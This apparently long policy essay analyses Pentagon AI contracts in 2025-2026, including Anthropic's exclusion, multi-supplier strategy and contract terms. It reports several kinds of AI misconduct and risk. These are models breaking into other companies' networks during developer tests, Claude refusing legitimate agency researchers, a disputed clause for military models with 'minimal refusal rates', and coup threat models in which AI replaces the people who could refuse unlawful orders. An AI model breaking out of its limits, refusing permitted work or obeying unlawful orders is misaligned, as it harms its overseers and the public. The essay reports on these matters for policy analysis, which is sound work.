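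Neither side became dependent on the other. The project continued after Google left, and the government did not shut Google out of defence work. Google later won a share of the 2022 cloud contract and one of the 2025 AI awards. This is what one would expect when a company refuses work in a commercial relationship.

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 went very differently. The cases are not identical, since Google let its Maven contract run out, while Anthropic wanted to keep selling on its own terms. But the University of Oxford's *Pentagon Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) points out that the Pentagon could have terminated the contract or reopened it to competition. Instead, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Maven is good evidence that the 2025 contracts were routine when they were signed, but not that the government's behaviour the following year was routine.

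### Deals in Britain and France

Governments with a different relationship to the developers are signing similar agreements, which suggests that the contracts are not a peculiarly American sign of fusion between the state and AI developers. The British government signed memorandums of understanding on using AI in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, though these did not commit it to buy anything. Purchases followed in September, when the Ministry of Defence agreed to buy secure cloud services from Google for £400 million, and in October, when the Ministry of Justice arranged for about 2,500 of its staff to use ChatGPT.

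In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large models. It lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models, and the systems are to run on infrastructure in France. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it is weak evidence of how much the customer will spend.

AI developers' deals with other governments make the American contracts weaker evidence that the state and the companies are merging. Governments that want AI sign agreements with AI developers whether or not they are merging with them. The British deal is an especially clear example, because it is hard to see how Britain could merge with an American company that answers to American law. Britain instead risks depending on a foreign supplier it cannot control.

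The French case is less reassuring. France chose a national company partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and its state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral. Public money, a national supplier and a military customer tie the state and the developer more closely than a contract capped at $200 million does. But France has not excluded rivals by law, and Mistral sells mainly to private businesses, so the deal still looks much more like industrial policy than a fusion of state and company. The fact that many governments sign such contracts does not make them safe, since those governments could all be becoming dependent on a few developers at the same time.

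### Whether AI is different

The main objection to all these comparisons is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation is now needed to hold power. Trucks, chips and cloud storage made soldiers and officials more productive, but rulers still needed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument about coups, and Project Maven illustrates it on a small scale. Google left the project because thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to it. If AI systems had been doing those employees' work, there might have been no such protest.

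Defenders of the routine view can reply that AI cannot do this yet, as the coup researchers accept, and that the contracts do not show it happening. The objection is also too broad. If buying AI is a sign of concentrated power because AI may one day be dangerous, then so is giving ChatGPT to 2,500 British justice officials, and the word "sign" no longer distinguishes one case from another. Evidence for the objection would have to be something like a military unit giving software a job that previously required an officer's consent.

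The case for routine procurement is right about what the contracts show, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat AI like any other purchase. A chip does the same thing throughout its life, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a service with a much more capable one while the customer's staff keep using the same interface. OpenAI's government offer includes information about what is coming next so that agencies can plan for it. An agency could therefore gain very different abilities without a new purchase that would give Congress or a rival bidder a reason to look.

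The safeguards would then have to be in the original agreement, and Tillipman thinks ordinary commercial buying is bad at putting them there. The rules that leave a seller's terms in place also make it hard for the government to get audit rights, information about how a system works and protection against lock-in to one supplier. She accepts that it is normal for a contractor to limit how the government uses its product. But she does not think procurement rules were designed to settle questions about domestic surveillance or lethal targeting, which she wants Congress and the courts to decide.

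## The case that the question is which side controls the other

Tillipman's doubt that purchasing rules can settle questions of surveillance and targeting leads to a third reading of the contracts. On this reading, the state and the developers are rivals, rather than merging or simply trading, and the contracts are where they fight over who decides what military AI may do. Hegseth and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have stated the two opposing worries most openly, though each was a party to the fight and stood to gain from winning it.

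### Hegseth's comparison with Boeing

At a Senate hearing in spring 2026, Hegseth likened Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", Financial Express reported. He had already used the comparison when speaking with Amodei in February, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits*. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and the law limits both officials, whereas a supplier answers to its owners. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, unelected people share in military command.

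Commentators with no stake in the contract accept much of this. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the principle "entirely defensible" and warns of a patchwork of private restrictions if every contractor could veto particular uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, makes the same point using the example of Lockheed Martin and the F-35 fighter's missions. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, also imagines a different president in 2029 and an xAI that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Surely that president should be able to drop xAI. People who side with Anthropic because they distrust the present administration may find that case harder.

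The comparison works best against a supplier that wants to judge operations one at a time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. That would be a bad arrangement in the middle of a battle. But Michael gave this account while defending a lawsuit, and Amodei says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

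Hegseth's complaint about a veto is weaker against limits that both sides agreed in advance. According to the University of Oxford commentary, the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the July 2025 contract, and the Pentagon did not require "any lawful use" terms until January 2026, when it ordered them into all its contracts within 180 days. Aircraft makers also tell their customers what an aircraft cannot safely do, and limits such as a maximum speed aren't considered vetoes. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is partly a safety limit of this kind, because he thinks today's models are too unreliable for the job. Hegseth's complaint has more force against Amodei's objection to mass surveillance of Americans, which is mostly not about reliability, since he would oppose it even if Claude did it well.

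Unlike an aircraft, a model can also refuse a request, which makes Hegseth's worry stronger than his comparison suggests. A clause in Boeing's contract would not stop a pilot in the air, but a restriction trained into a model might stop an analyst mid-operation. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's supply-chain-risk label accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the military needed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. That was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The incident shows that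 Claude sometimes refuses legitimate users, but it is weak evidence about the version built for national security customers.

Software updates give an AI developer limited control over a military customer. Makers of modern military aircraft also supply new software, and the California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it had no technical means to enforce its contractual bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

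On this evidence, Anthropic's supposed veto was only a right to object to a breach or to stop selling. Stopping sales is a serious threat only when the buyer has no other supplier. Commanders reportedly relied heavily on Claude, and Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quoted a defense official: "The problem for these guys is they are that good." Hegseth, however, told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If he was right, Anthropic could not have vetoed much. The official's account would mean that the Pentagon's problem was having let itself depend on one company, rather than a veto.

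### Amodei's argument for limits

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts from the same premise as the coup researchers at Forethought, that repression depends on people who can refuse. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get round those safeguards. He worries most that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

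He still wants democracies to have military AI, "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he asks for caution with these and for oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

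Amodei argues that American laws against mass surveillance did not anticipate AI. A government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution. Until now this would have been pointless, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. His second example, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), is closer to present practice. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for everyone.

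Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. This does not really answer Amodei. If "mass surveillance" means only what the law already prohibits, the promise does not cover analysis of the bought records. If the Pentagon meant to rule out that analysis too, it is hard to see what it would have lost by keeping the limit, apart from the principle that suppliers do not set limits.

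CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic security, independently supports the idea that AI changes what existing law permits in practice. Its example is a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such linguists are rare, so an agency must choose carefully whom to assign them to listen to. AI would remove that constraint without any change in the law.

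Even so, a supplier's limits are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic's chief executive could drop them, and the company could gain or lose business by keeping them, so its motives are mixed. The court's findings about Anthropic's lack of access also count against Amodei, because a company that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model would probably not learn of a breach unless someone inside told it. Rozenshtein adds that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will buy unrestricted AI from another developer. The limits were therefore much weaker than Hegseth feared, and weaker than the public would need.

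### Several suppliers, bound by law

Whichever side wins, a few people end up with most of the power. Under Hegseth's principle, the president and the defense secretary may use AI for anything the law permits, and their own lawyers are the first to judge what it permits. Amodei's principle lets the executives of a private company decide which lawful uses are too dangerous. Amodei concedes part of this, since his list of those who might abuse powerful AI includes China's Communist Party, competitive democracies, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

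Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose dividing the power instead. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers, require it to follow the law, and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. This would partly answer both men. The military could carry on if one supplier refused, and a leader with unlawful plans would have to get past several systems built by different companies.

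Whether having several suppliers protects against a leader who gives unlawful orders depends on how the military divides the work among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four suppliers and each one's system has an independent 50% chance of complying with an unlawful order. If the leader needs all four because each runs a different part of the military, the chance that they all comply is about 6%. If any one of them can do the whole job, the chance that at least one complies is about 94%. Buying interchangeable products from rivals protects the Pentagon against its suppliers, but it can make it easier for a leader to find a supplier that will not object.

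Identical terms weaken the protection further. All eight companies in the Pentagon's 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology. Four systems that follow the same rule are likely to accept or refuse the same order together. If they always did, the 6% in the example would rise to 50%, the same as with one supplier. Having several developers would still keep prices down and help against a fault or hidden loyalty in one company's model. It would do little against a government that misused all the models within the agreed terms, and a developer that insisted on stricter terms could lose business to its competitors.

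Much therefore depends on the requirement to follow the law, which does not close the gaps that Amodei describes. Some contract terms also depend on the Pentagon's internal rules, which the Pentagon can change, as Rozenshtein observed on the Lawfare podcast in March 2026. Forethought's hope for terms of service depends partly on the technology enforcing them, but the appeals court treated restrictions built into the model as a reasonable ground for excluding Anthropic. If that ruling stands, a developer that follows Forethought's advice may risk its place in defence work. The full court could still rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

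Rozenshtein proposes legislation. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what developers must or must not build into them, and it could require reports on how the military uses them. These rules would still apply if the supplier or president changed. They would also fit Hegseth's principle that only the law should bind the military, and Amodei has asked for new civil liberties laws. Hegseth and Amodei disagree about what should happen until Congress acts, and so far it has set few substantive rules.

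### Control without ownership

A government can control a company without owning it. Writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalisation" to describe a state gradually gaining a say in a developer's decisions through contracts, regulation and threats while the developer remains privately owned.

Several of the Pentagon's actions in 2026 fit that description. It set one contract standard for every supplier. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its model without restrictions. He then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence, which put the company's income from private customers at risk. Rozenshtein mentions reports that eight of the ten largest American companies use its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this wider ban had no basis in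 the statute and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

Punishing one developer can also put pressure on others. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials argue the appeals ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" and will discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The officials served in administrations of both parties, though the best-known signatories worked for Democratic presidents. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has backed the Pentagon in the same case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats posed by frontier models.

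It is hard to tell whether this pressure has worked on any developer. Eight companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, but some would have accepted them anyway, and Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Better evidence would be a developer giving up a limit it had previously defended, soon after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A developer also has some bargaining power over the government if it has a model that the government cannot get elsewhere. Within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

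Supporters of the contest explanation can describe any concession as a lost round, so it is useful only if it predicts something that the fusion and routine procurement explanations do not.

| Test | Fusion | Routine procurement | Contest for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Both sides grow more dependent and accept it | The buyer can switch at a reasonable cost | Each side tries to reduce its own dependence and exploit the other's |
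| Outside checks | Joint work escapes courts and Congress | Ordinary audits and disclosure apply | Disputes become public as each side looks for allies |
| Access to models | The state gets the best models and others do not | The state gets secure editions of products sold to others | Access becomes a bargaining chip |
| Limits on use | The two sides write them together, and outsiders cannot change them | Commercial negotiation settles them | Each side tries to impose its own, and they change with bargaining power |
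| Refusal | Neither side can refuse | Refusal costs the contract and little else | Refusal happens, and the other side retaliates beyond the contract |

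## How much money is involved, and how many suppliers

If the state and the AI developers were merging, the developers would rely on Pentagon money and the Pentagon would have nobody else to buy from. Public figures show fairly clearly whether the developers rely on that money. They are less useful for judging how many suppliers the Pentagon has, because the military may not be able to use every company it has signed.

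### Ceilings, commitments and payments

The government commits money ("obligates" it, in budget language) when it takes on a legal duty to spend a particular sum, and it pays after the company has done the work and sent a bill. Payments therefore cannot exceed commitments, and both can be far below the contract's ceiling.

The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when OpenAI signed a contract in June 2025. The Navy committed about $30 million to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for wireless networks for its civilian mariners, according to the Department of Defense notices for the same day.

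Nine months later, the Pentagon's commitment to OpenAI was still $2.0 million, according to a HigherGov record last updated on 31 March 2026. The Pentagon had extended the agreement's end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The database probably leaves out the rest of the $200 million because the Pentagon has not yet ordered that work. HigherGov also lists $2.0 million for Anthropic's agreement, but that record dates from August 2025, a month after signing.

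The four commitments came to about $8 million at signing. OpenAI's record suggests the total may not have risen much by spring 2026, though the Pentagon could have added money to the other agreements. Neither the notices nor the database entries list payments.

The developers also earned money from the military outside these contracts. HigherGov shows that Cyber Command committed all $3.5 million of its much less publicised agreement with OpenAI, more than the CDAO had committed under the famous one. The Pentagon used Claude to analyse imagery and other intelligence under Anthropic's $200 million agreement, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but the military also used it separately through Palantir. Anthropic's own contract therefore covers only part of the military's use of Claude.

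### What the contracts are worth to the developers

The ceiling still shows the most that a developer could have earned. If the Pentagon spent all $200 million evenly over two years, OpenAI would receive $100 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion (Sherwood News, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The contract would then bring in at most 0.5% of that revenue.

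The award's share of OpenAI's revenue depends somewhat on the assumptions. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the award was due to end in about a year, while many large Pentagon technology contracts spread spending over several years. Spending the whole ceiling in one year would double the share to 1%. Using the $10 billion run rate that OpenAI reported in June 2025 would double it again, to 2%. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed is about what a company with a $20 billion run rate earns in an hour.

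The same contract mattered more to Anthropic because it was smaller. By its own account, its run-rate revenue was over $5 billion in August 2025, the month after it signed, and about $9 billion at the end of the year. The $100 million a year would have been about 2% of run-rate revenue in August and 1.1% at the end of the year. That share roughly halved within months because sales to other customers were growing so quickly.

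Palantir depends far more on government work than OpenAI does. In 2024 it earned a little over half of its roughly $2.9 billion in revenue from government customers. Its ten-year Army agreement could bring in an average of $1 billion a year, about a third of that revenue. Losing the Army's business would severely damage Palantir's finances, while losing the CDAO contract would have little effect on OpenAI's.

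The contracts are small for the Pentagon too. By Breaking Defense's figures, the four ceilings add up to less than 0.1% of its annual budget.

The sums could become much larger. The Trump administration planned $1.5 trillion of defence spending for fiscal 2027, including nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reporting. Much of the $54 billion would presumably buy drones rather than language models, but if developers got 2% of it, they would receive more in a year than the four 2025 contract ceilings combined.

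It is now doubtful that Congress will provide the $54 billion for the military AI programme. The money was in a separate $350 billion bill that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and analysts expect the bill to die when the new Congress meets in January. Adam Smith, the Democrat likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold total defence spending to $1 trillion. An election that can block this much military AI funding is a considerable check, and a sign that ordinary oversight of the budget still works.

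### Influence that revenue does not measure

A customer that provides 1% of a company's revenue would not usually have much power over it. But the US government also regulates AI developers and controls things they need. Federal export rules restrict which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, and federal agencies have a say in some permits for data centres and power lines. Officials can also choose whether to investigate a company. A developer might therefore accept an unprofitable contract to keep the administration's goodwill, and might worry about losing a contract for reasons other than the lost revenue.

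Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates how small its contract was compared with the investment in the company. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that over 200 investors had put more than $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the month before the dispute came to a head. That is 300 times the contract's ceiling. The threat to this investment came from the government's wider powers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the supply-chain-risk designation exposes other firms that rely on Claude in their government work to legal risk and disruption. Anthropic could also lose customers outside government work who would rather avoid the risk.

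Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, though Adevărul notes that this is the company's own figure and that no court has established it. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling shares on the Nasdaq exchange, more than any company had raised in a first sale. The next day, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares were already falling that morning, so his remarks cannot explain the whole drop. Still, investors have more reason to pay attention to a Pentagon official than to an executive at any other customer that makes up 1% of Anthropic's business.

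Low prices also make revenue a poor guide to how much the government relies on the developers, because an agency can come to need a product that costs it almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to GSA (2025). OpenAI claims that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, though they may not all use it.

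### From one model to eight suppliers

The Pentagon appears to have relied on Claude for most of its frontier AI work on classified networks until early 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake regardless of one's view of the dispute.

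TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that Microsoft's OpenAI-based service and Google's isolated systems were already cleared for classified work. Other models were therefore nominally available, and the Pentagon's dependence on Claude came at least partly from its own choices about what to install. Dependence of that kind is easier to fix than dependence caused by a lack of alternatives.

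On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on classified networks, and then added Oracle. Noury reported in Military Times that the systems would run at Impact Levels 6 and 7.

| Company | What it mainly brings | Position before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own frontier models | Had announced a classified agreement in March |
| Google | Its own frontier models, and cloud computing | Already had clearance for classified data |
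| SpaceX | Grok, the model built by xAI | xAI held one of the July 2025 awards |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, including access to OpenAI's models | Long-standing classified supplier |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Long-standing classified supplier |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | Shared the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract |
| Nvidia | Its open Nemotron models | New to classified AI work |
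| Reflection | Open models | New to classified AI work |

Of the companies on the list, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are frontier developers. The cloud companies mostly provide computers to run other companies' models, and AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reported that it was unclear whether the agreements changed much for Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement on the list was the one it had announced in March.

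A Pentagon official told reporters that some companies had active contracts and others were still waiting for formal ones, according to the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the revenue calculation for 2026, which matters because the 2026 agreements cover more sensitive work than the 2025 awards did.

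Nvidia and Reflection may matter more than their size in this market suggests. Both publish models that others can download and run. If the Pentagon keeps a copy of such a model on its own machines, the maker cannot take it away by ending a contract. An open model good enough for a task would limit what any frontier developer could demand, though the best closed models may be better at the hardest work.

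Michael has given two reasons for wanting several suppliers. In May he told CNBC that the Pentagon had looked for more providers after learning that its one partner did not want to work with it in the way the Pentagon wanted. In September he put more weight on quality, telling Vincent and other reporters that the leading model changes every month or even every week, so a military with only one could be left with a model that had fallen behind. Any sensible buyer would give the second reason, but the first is about leverage and better fits a contest for control. An official content to let the state and a developer depend on each other would be unlikely to give either reason.

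The Pentagon also widened its choice of AI models for office work on 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform had offered only Google's models for almost nine months, although officials had said at its launch that others, including Claude, would follow soon.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

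In February 2026 Hegseth said that the Pentagon would stop using Claude by the end of August. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the move away from Claude was about two-thirds done, with OpenAI's and Google's models among the replacements. On 10 September he said it was about 90% done and that all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago". In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

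The Pentagon has an interest in the switch looking easy, because that would make its decision to exclude Anthropic look better. In Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, people who had worked with the military told the BBC that the Pentagon had used Claude until the week before the October announcement, including for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and that Claude was built into Maven. Michael's "months ago" and this account are unlikely to both be right about Maven, unless he meant only part of the system.

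Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the removal of Claude and rival developers were eager to help, but it still took about eight months and overran his deadline by more than a month. An agency with less money and no such order might never finish. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the delay showed that such tools are not "plug and play".

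The Pentagon apparently replaced the supplier it had depended on most during a war. This is the strongest evidence in the figures against fusion, because if neither side could do without the other, the Pentagon would probably have backed down or failed. A large organisation might well take as long as the Pentagon did to replace software that its staff use every day.

When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. That is narrower than saying it had stopped. In May, he had also treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate matter because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. The Pentagon could replace Claude as an analyst's tool while the government still wanted something that Anthropic was unusually good at.

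It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent anonymously that it takes 20 minutes there to do what takes four hours on government systems. That gap may have little to do with the models, since GenAI.mil did not let staff build their own agents or connect the AI to their email.

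Those limits also mean that most staff have not yet built much of their work around any one model, so switching is probably easier now than it will be later. Another official has told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. If that becomes normal, having three developers on the platform will protect the Pentagon against losing any one of them, but it will find it much harder to manage without any of them.

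## What the agreements contain, and who can check them

The sums in a contract don't show what else the two sides give each other, but The Intercept's lawsuit made some of that public. The documents Biddle described in September 2026 come from the four 2025 agreements and their later amendments. The set is incomplete, since Biddle had OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for the other companies. The Intercept is also in a separate dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

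### What the two sides promised each other

Besides the prototypes, all four developers agreed to exchange information with the buyer. Software buyers usually get and give less information.

| Promise | What the parties agreed | Nearest equivalent in ordinary defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the developers | The Pentagon may share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI | Weapons makers with security clearances receive threat briefings and secret requirements |
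| Information for the Pentagon | The developers brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading | Suppliers often show the Pentagon their research plans |
| Training | The developers teach staff, and Google leads seminars on "responsible AI" | Most complex equipment comes with training |
| Tabletop exercises | The developers' engineers and policy experts play through simulated scenarios with officials | Companies join war games, though seldom as part of a product contract |
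| Advice on strategy | The developers comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI | Consultants do this, usually without selling the product |
| Risk forecasts | The developers predict the dangers of their own future models | Makers report hazards, and independent testers check them |
| Engineers with military units | OpenAI alone, from February 2026 | Manufacturers' technicians work on bases and in war zones |

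The advice on strategy is the most unusual of these. When an agency pays a company to help write its requirements, conflict-of-interest rules normally bar that company from competing for the resulting work, because it could tailor the requirements to its own product. Those rules are part of the standard purchasing regulations, which don't automatically apply to prototype agreements, so Google could agree to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI" while selling frontier AI to the same office.

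The Pentagon had a reason to ask the developers, since few people outside them knew in 2025 what the next models would be able to do. It also asked four competitors, so if one company pushed its own product, the other three would have a reason to object. But this does little to protect against advice that suits all four. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that the developers' risk forecasts tend to stress dangers that serve their own interests, such as a supposed AI arms race. If she is right, asking another developer would not help, and the Pentagon would need advice from someone with no commercial interest in the answer.

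The Pentagon may also brief developers on its missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", which seems to leave room for military needs to influence what a company builds and when it releases it. That influence would matter more for AI models than for missiles, because developers sell much the same models to civilian buyers too. But the clause only permits such briefings, and Biddle does not report any case in which one changed a model or delayed a release.

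OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, which the 2025 agreements did not. The engineers would help government staff to install and use the company's AI, and can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The clause is narrower, since it covers help with using the software, but at a command that is choosing targets there may be little difference between the two.

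Placing engineers with units could make the military more dependent on OpenAI, if the units come to need them. It could also let the company see how its models are used, which Anthropic never could. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Engineers at a command might see such a use and object to it, although secrecy rules might stop them from telling their own employer. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that may deal with this, but the government blacked out all of it. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that the two companies have none, because their classified agreements are still to come.

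### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A high refusal rate, meaning that a model often declines requests, can be a problem for an army. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a clause that would have addressed such refusals, and a dispute over whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause.

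The clause is in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document does not describe the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to the contents of an expanded P00003.

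The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and the government marked none of the documents it released as a draft. The Pentagon's account of the clause then changed several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the released document was the signed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
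3. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying.
4. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without a definite date.

OpenAI's position was firmer. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract left it out. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial covers less than Evans's, because a version replaced by a later amendment would no longer be "active".

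A records office could easily have attached the wrong draft, particularly if both sides were exchanging several versions under one number. But the government's lawyer at first said otherwise, and OpenAI had signed something about P00003 three weeks before the February amendment. The signed text of P00003 would show whether this happened. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, which might also help, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

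Both sides say the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. If OpenAI turned the request down and the Pentagon gave way, this was ordinary bargaining and counts against fusion. If the clause was in force for even three weeks, OpenAI had agreed to supply a model that its public customers could not get, and its denial was false.

Khlaaf thinks minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because a model could answer nearly every request while the contract still ruled out some uses, as OpenAI says its contract does for surveillance and weapons. But contract restrictions work only if people follow them. Forethought's coup researchers hope for military AI that refuses unlawful orders, and a model trained to refuse as little as possible would be unlikely to do that unless its makers also trained it to tell unlawful orders from lawful ones.

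### Links outside the contracts

The Army swore in four people from the technology industry as reserve lieutenant colonels on 13 June 2025, three days before the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract. They form a unit called Detachment 201, and one of them, Kevin Weil, was then OpenAI's chief product officer. The timing probably means little, because a competitive award takes far longer than three days to prepare, and a different part of the Pentagon awarded the contract.

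The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Federal law bars officials, including reserve officers on duty, from working on particular matters that affect their employer's finances. It applies much less clearly to general advice about technology, which is what the Army wanted from the four. The contracts raise the same difficulty, since the companies also advise on strategy while selling the product. But the Army can at least give orders to the reservists.

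A less formal arrangement followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* said that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from frontier developers, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. A 1972 law requires many such advisory groups to announce their meetings and open them to the public, but whether it covers this one depends on how the Pentagon sets it up.

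*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures. Lawmakers called its AI strategy "ad-hoc", and technology companies were suggesting ways to keep federal contracts flowing. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, so there was good reason to act, and some reason for secrecy because details of a weakness help attackers. Still, rules that officials and developers write together in private are close to what we would expect from fusion. They would be much stronger evidence of it if Congress or a court had tried to see them and failed.

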